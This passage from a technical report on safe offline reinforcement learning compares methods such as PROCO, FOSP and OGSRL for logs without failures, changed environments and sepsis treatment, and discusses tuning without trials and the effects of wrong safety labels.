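Wachi and colleagues state that near-optimal targets don't imply a near-optimal policy, because the search can't go beyond what the transformer learned from the log. If no logged delivery used the service corridor behind the post room, the transformer is unlikely to use it, whatever targets the designer enters. The restriction is stricter in SPoRt, where a policy within the ratio limit can never take an action that the base policy never takes.

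SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, starts from a cautious policy but can learn new behaviour online, so it doesn't have this limitation. They repeated their race car experiment with a starting policy trained on logged data, and the car's performance improved while it stayed within the cost limit throughout. However, SOOPER has to learn the car's dynamics, while PLS only has to learn how two numbers affect the average reward and cost.

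## Missing unsafe data, changed conditions and tuning without trials

The benchmark logs in the previous sections contain many unsafe steps, and most tests use the simulator that produced the data. Researchers can also check their settings by running a policy. But the designer of the office robot may have a log with no failures, a building that has changed since the data was collected, and no permission to experiment.

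### Logs without failures

Suppose an attendant walks behind the robot during data collection and grabs its handle whenever it heads for the stairs too fast. Each of these recordings ends with the robot on safe floor, one metre from the strip and moving too fast to stop before reaching it. The log doesn't show what would have happened without the attendant, so this final state has the same label as one in the middle of the corridor.

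FISOR can't learn about danger from a log without unsafe states. Every hazard score is −1, so every logged state counts as feasible and the reward phase pursues reward everywhere. FOCAL also depends on unsafe data, since *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* assumes a log with both safe and unsafe trajectories. Imitation doesn't guarantee safety either, because a policy trained to imitate safe-only data can still reach states outside that data when it runs, as *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points out.

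Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, replace the missing failures with imagined ones, based on a written description of the hazard. Their method, PROCO, works in five steps:

1. A language model receives the meaning of each number in the robot's observations, a description of what is unsafe, and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the description. It writes a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe.
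2. The program has to catch every one of up to 100 recorded unsafe samples, if the designer has any, and flag between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it fails, the language model sees the percentages and tries again, up to ten times.
3. Seven neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state. PROCO keeps the five that predict best on held-out data.
4. Starting from logged states, PROCO simulates the current policy's action with some random noise added, usually for a single step, and keeps only the simulations with a violation. A predicted state counts as unsafe if the program flags any of the five networks' predictions.
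5. An existing method such as FISOR learns its hazard estimate from these simulations and the relabelled log. Its reward estimate and policy still learn from the log alone.

The extra caution in the first step makes up for the short simulations. A one-step simulation can find only violations that are one step away, so the program moves the boundary outwards until doomed states in the log lie next to it. In one task, the description defined anything within 0.3 metres of a hazard as unsafe. The first program used that distance and flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third set the final distance at 0.45 metres.

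Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They removed all unsafe data from the training logs but kept states from which a violation was hard or impossible to avoid. They also set aside 100 unsafe samples per task to check the program. The table shows average DSRL-style scores with a cost limit of 10. CAPS is the policy-switching method from the section on estimation.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Tasks within the limit with PROCO |
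|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |

When trained on the full benchmark data, FISOR stayed within the cost limit on nearly every task in several papers' tests. Without unsafe data, it exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks. Plain imitation of the safe data also exceeded the limit on all 17, with an average cost of 4.44 times the limit.

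The paper reports "safety improvements" of 427% to 1,011%, which are reductions in cost as a percentage of the cost limit. As a share of the original cost, the reductions are 79% to 94%, which is still large. The lower cost came with lower reward. FISOR with PROCO had a reward score of 0.03 or lower on six tasks, about as little as the worst episodes in the log.

A method like PROCO is still needed when the data include a few recorded failures. When Xue and colleagues put back a tenth of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was about seven times the limit in each of three random selections, compared with about 0.75 times the limit with PROCO. When they restored all the unsafe data, PROCO improved safety somewhat but lowered reward somewhat.

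The learned dynamics model contributes to these results only when the simulations are short. Relabeling the log with the cautious program, without any simulation, gave an average cost of 1.27. One-step simulations reduced it to 0.60, but five-step simulations raised it to 4.41. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict.

### When the description is wrong or incomplete

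None of the experiments tests PROCO with a false description. The closest experiments weaken its first two steps. Leaving out the instruction to be cautious raised the average cost from 0.60 to 1.51, and skipping the check against data raised it to 1.45. With a different language model, DeepSeek R1, the average cost was 0.97.

One task shows how a correct description can produce wrong labels. The walking robot Walker2d is unsafe above a speed of 2.3415. The first program applied that limit with a 5% margin but missed 2 of the 100 unsafe samples, because the observations record the speed at the end of each step and the robot may have been faster during it. A 10% margin missed one sample, and the program then used 15%.

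The recorded failures revealed this error, so a designer without any would have missed it. Even a program that catches all 100 samples could miss up to 3% of similar ones, by the failure-free bound at 95% confidence. The true figure may be higher because the language model can revise its program several times against the same samples.

Leaving a hazard out of the description altogether is worse. Suppose the building's managers describe the stairs but not a glass door at the end of the corridor. The program never flags the door, so PROCO counts every simulated collision with it as free of violations and discards it. Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO doesn't make the original method underestimate danger more, but here the original method already treats the door as harmless.

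The program must flag at least 10% of the safe log, so if the cautious controller never went near the stairs, the program would have to widen the strip until it covered ordinary corridor. The program must also be able to work out from the observations whether a state is unsafe, and the method can't yet use camera images. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the program instead of a language model.

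### Fine-tuning after the environment changes

Even a complete log describes the building only as it was when the data was collected. If new furniture blocks part of the corridor, an offline policy may drive into it for the same reason that an outdated safety critic rates a fast approach to the stairs as safe. One response is to let the robot keep learning after deployment, starting from the offline policy.

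Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, do this with a world model, a learned simulator that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and the cost. In the offline phase, the policy learns to imitate each logged action with the weight

$$w=u\,e^{\beta_r A_r}+(1-u)\,e^{-\beta_c A_c},$$

where $u$ is the estimated probability of avoiding every unsafe state from here on, $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the action's reward and cost advantages, and $\beta_r$ and $\beta_c$ are fixed settings. When $u$ is near 1, reward decides which actions the policy copies. As $u$ falls, low cost matters more.

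FOSP then freezes this policy and trains a second one online. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the robot chooses between them at random, giving better odds to the action with the higher estimated reward minus cost. The frozen policy keeps early performance from collapsing, but it can't block the second policy's actions. The estimates are learned and may be wrong about an obstacle that isn't in the log.

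In five simulated navigation tasks with camera images as input, the average reward rose from 11.1 to 16.2 during half a million online steps, and the average cost per episode fell from 7.6 to 0.5. A version of Recovery RL with a world model ended with less than half as much reward and a slightly higher cost. Both phases used the same tasks, so these figures measure the value of additional experience. To test a changed environment, Cao and colleagues moved an agent to a task with more hazards and more kinds of hazard. FOSP earned more reward and fine-tuned more safely there than SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model method.

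Another experiment used a real robot arm that had to reach a goal without touching obstacles. Its log included violations, and a person recorded rewards and costs by hand. Three new tasks had obstacles or targets that were missing from the log, and the arm was tested 20 times on each task at every stage.

| Stage | Reached the goal (of 60) | Hit an obstacle (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18 | 32 |
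| During fine-tuning | 24 | 25 |
| After fine-tuning | 35 | 14 |

The improvement took only 40 network updates, but the arm still hit something in nearly a quarter of the final tests. Even on the two best tasks, with 4 collisions in 20 tests each, the true collision rate could be as high as 40% at 95% confidence. This kind of fine-tuning suits a slow arm among plastic obstacles, but 25 violations in 60 trials would be unacceptable at the top of a stairwell.

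FOSP also depends on a log that balances safe and unsafe data. In simulation, too much safe data made the policy aggressive, with frequent violations, while too much unsafe data made it overly cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute both results to the world model, which predicts costs badly when one kind of data is scarce.

### Staying near recorded states

In medicine, researchers can't let a policy learn by trial and error on patients. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, instead keep the policy close to situations that doctors have already treated. Their method, OGSRL, treats leaving the data as a cost of its own. A "guardian" function $g(s,a)$ is 1 if a combination of patient state and treatment lies outside the well-recorded region and 0 otherwise, and training in a learned model adds the constraint

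$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_g .$$

Many offline methods penalise only unfamiliar actions, but a series of familiar actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state. For example, each dose might be ordinary, but no doctor would have given so many in a row. The constraint on $g$ covers both unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states.

The researchers used records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, the policy chooses an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is higher when a standard organ-failure score is lower. Two medical constraints require oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a minimum urine output.

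Without the guardian, the policy's doses almost never matched the doctors', and its average reward was 7.7, compared with 73.5 for standard care. With the guardian, 55% of the doses matched, the average reward was 111.0, and the estimated mortality was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for standard care.

These deaths occur in a simulation that Yan and colleagues use to evaluate the policy. They start with a real patient's state, let the policy choose a treatment, and predict the next state from the most similar cases in the records. They count a death if the simulation reaches a recorded state of death. They also trained the policy in a simulator of the same kind, built from part of the same records, so it may score well by exploiting errors that the two simulators share.

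The records also omit some reasons why doctors chose a treatment. The policy's 13 inputs include age, oxygen saturation and urine output, but not blood pressure, although doctors often give vasopressors because blood pressure has dropped. Two patients can therefore have identical inputs even though one is much sicker. If the sicker patient receives the drug and dies, the model may attribute the death to the drug. More records of the same kind would not correct this error.

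The retrospective evaluation can't show that patients would have survived under the new doses, or that doctors could follow the recommendations safely. It also covers only about three days around the onset of sepsis, so it misses later deaths. The 78% reduction in simulated mortality could justify a carefully supervised clinical study, but it isn't an estimate of how many lives the new doses would save.

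OGSRL's theorem guarantees that, with enough samples, the guardian's region lies within the region that the data support. This adds little reassurance, because with a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence the theorem requires only 13 samples, far too few to outline a region defined by 13 patient features and two doses. Staying near the records also doesn't protect against changes in the world. If the office floor is newly polished, the robot can slip even in a familiar position.

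### Choosing settings without running the policy

Every method in this report requires choosing settings, such as the risk threshold, the size of the networks, the strength of a penalty and when to stop training. Researchers often train several versions, run them in the test environment and publish the best score. A designer with only logged data could not have identified the policy that earned that score. For example, the effect of O3SRL's maximum multiplier became clear only in trial runs. Picking the best of several noisy results also biases the published score.

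Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that much published work in offline reinforcement learning implicitly relies on such trials for tuning, often without saying how many. Scores from different papers then reflect different amounts of tuning as well as different algorithms. They also object to choosing new ranges of settings for each task, because this amounts to proposing a new method each time.

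To address this, they report performance as a function of the number of trial episodes. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with randomly chosen settings and repeatedly draw eight of them. A bandit algorithm selects which policy to try next and receives the reward from one episode. After each trial, they record the true average reward of the policy that currently looks best. Conventional published scores correspond to unlimited trials, at the far end of this curve.

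None of ten algorithms was consistently best across nine datasets. Three of them used learned dynamics models, and their inventors had tested them only on simulated robots in MuJoCo. Outside the walking and running tasks, these three never ranked above sixth and failed to beat plain imitation. PROCO's main results also come from a single benchmark family.

Jackson and colleagues found that more trials sometimes made the choice worse because of "distractor" policies, which have a lower average reward than the good ones but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always earns 8, while five distractors each earn 10 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise. After one trial of the good policy and one of a distractor, the distractor looks better 30% of the time. After one trial of each of the five distractors, at least one looks better 83% of the time. Repeated trials of each policy eventually correct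 the mistake. Similarly, a policy with rare accidents usually looks perfectly safe in its first trial.

The simplest way to tune without trials is to choose settings using the policy's own critic. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, selects settings by the critic's average value at the end of training. It uses 100 simulated episodes per policy only to check the choice. However, this rule can favour whichever settings make the critic most optimistic.

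In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) instead use a set of learned dynamics models. They first compare the models' prediction errors with how much their predictions differ from one another. If the errors are large but the predictions differ little, the models are overconfident and their settings need to change. Once the two measures match and are both small, they run each candidate policy in the models and use its median total reward to predict its performance.

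For policies trained with these models, the average error in predicted reward was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. The HalfCheetah figures include only the dataset sizes for which the check on the models gave a good result. On smaller datasets, the check gave a correct warning against deployment.

The same approach can choose settings for other offline algorithms. Its predictions correlated strongly and statistically significantly with true reward in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In the ten tasks that allowed a comparison, its predictions reached that level of correlation in six, compared with four for fitted Q-evaluation, one each for importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator, and none for DualDICE. An online tuning algorithm needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps in the real environment to match the offline choice on four tasks, and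 never matched it on a fifth. For the office robot, those steps amount to between 250 and 1,800 deliveries.

These results all concern reward and don't carry over directly to safety. A policy that enters the strip in 2% of simulated deliveries has a median of zero unsafe steps, and so does one that enters it in 49%. A designer would need the mean or a high percentile instead. Fellows and colleagues allow for such summaries, but a high percentile depends on rare events that the models may have learned from very few examples. Offline selection can reduce a long list of settings to one or two candidates, which still need a safety test on fresh data.

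### Wrong labels

Everything so far assumes that the labels of unsafe states are right. Suppose the labels miss a share $m$ of the unsafe steps and wrongly mark a share $f$ of the safe ones. A perfect estimator with unlimited data would then report

$$v_{\text{reported}}=(1-m)\,v+f\,(1-v),$$

where $v$ is the true visit rate. With a true rate of 0.5%, 40% of unsafe steps unmarked and no false alarms, the reported rate is 0.3%, and the policy meets a cap of 0.3%. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. In the other direction, false alarms on 0.2% of safe steps would use up two thirds of the same cap even for a policy that never enters the strip.

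The selection phase makes missed labels more harmful. If a sensor covers the strip except for a gap beside the wall, and the shortest route runs through that gap, the most rewarding "safe" policy will take that route. Its reported rate of visits to the strip would be zero, so it would pass any held-out test that relied on the same sensor.

Sometimes people can tell that an episode went badly but can't label each step. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from a small number of trajectories that people have marked as undesirable and many unmarked ones, without recorded rewards or costs. It uses multiple-instance learning, which uses labels on whole groups to infer which individual items are likely to be responsible. This saves labelling work and avoids defining the hazard in advance, but the method can learn only about dangers that appear in the marked trajectories.

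A designer can also check the labels directly by having a second person review a random sample of steps marked as safe. In the example with 40% of unsafe steps unmarked, missed steps make up 0.2% of the log, so the reviewer would have to check about 1,500 steps to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who doesn't think of the glass door as a hazard will still mark every step in front of it as safe.
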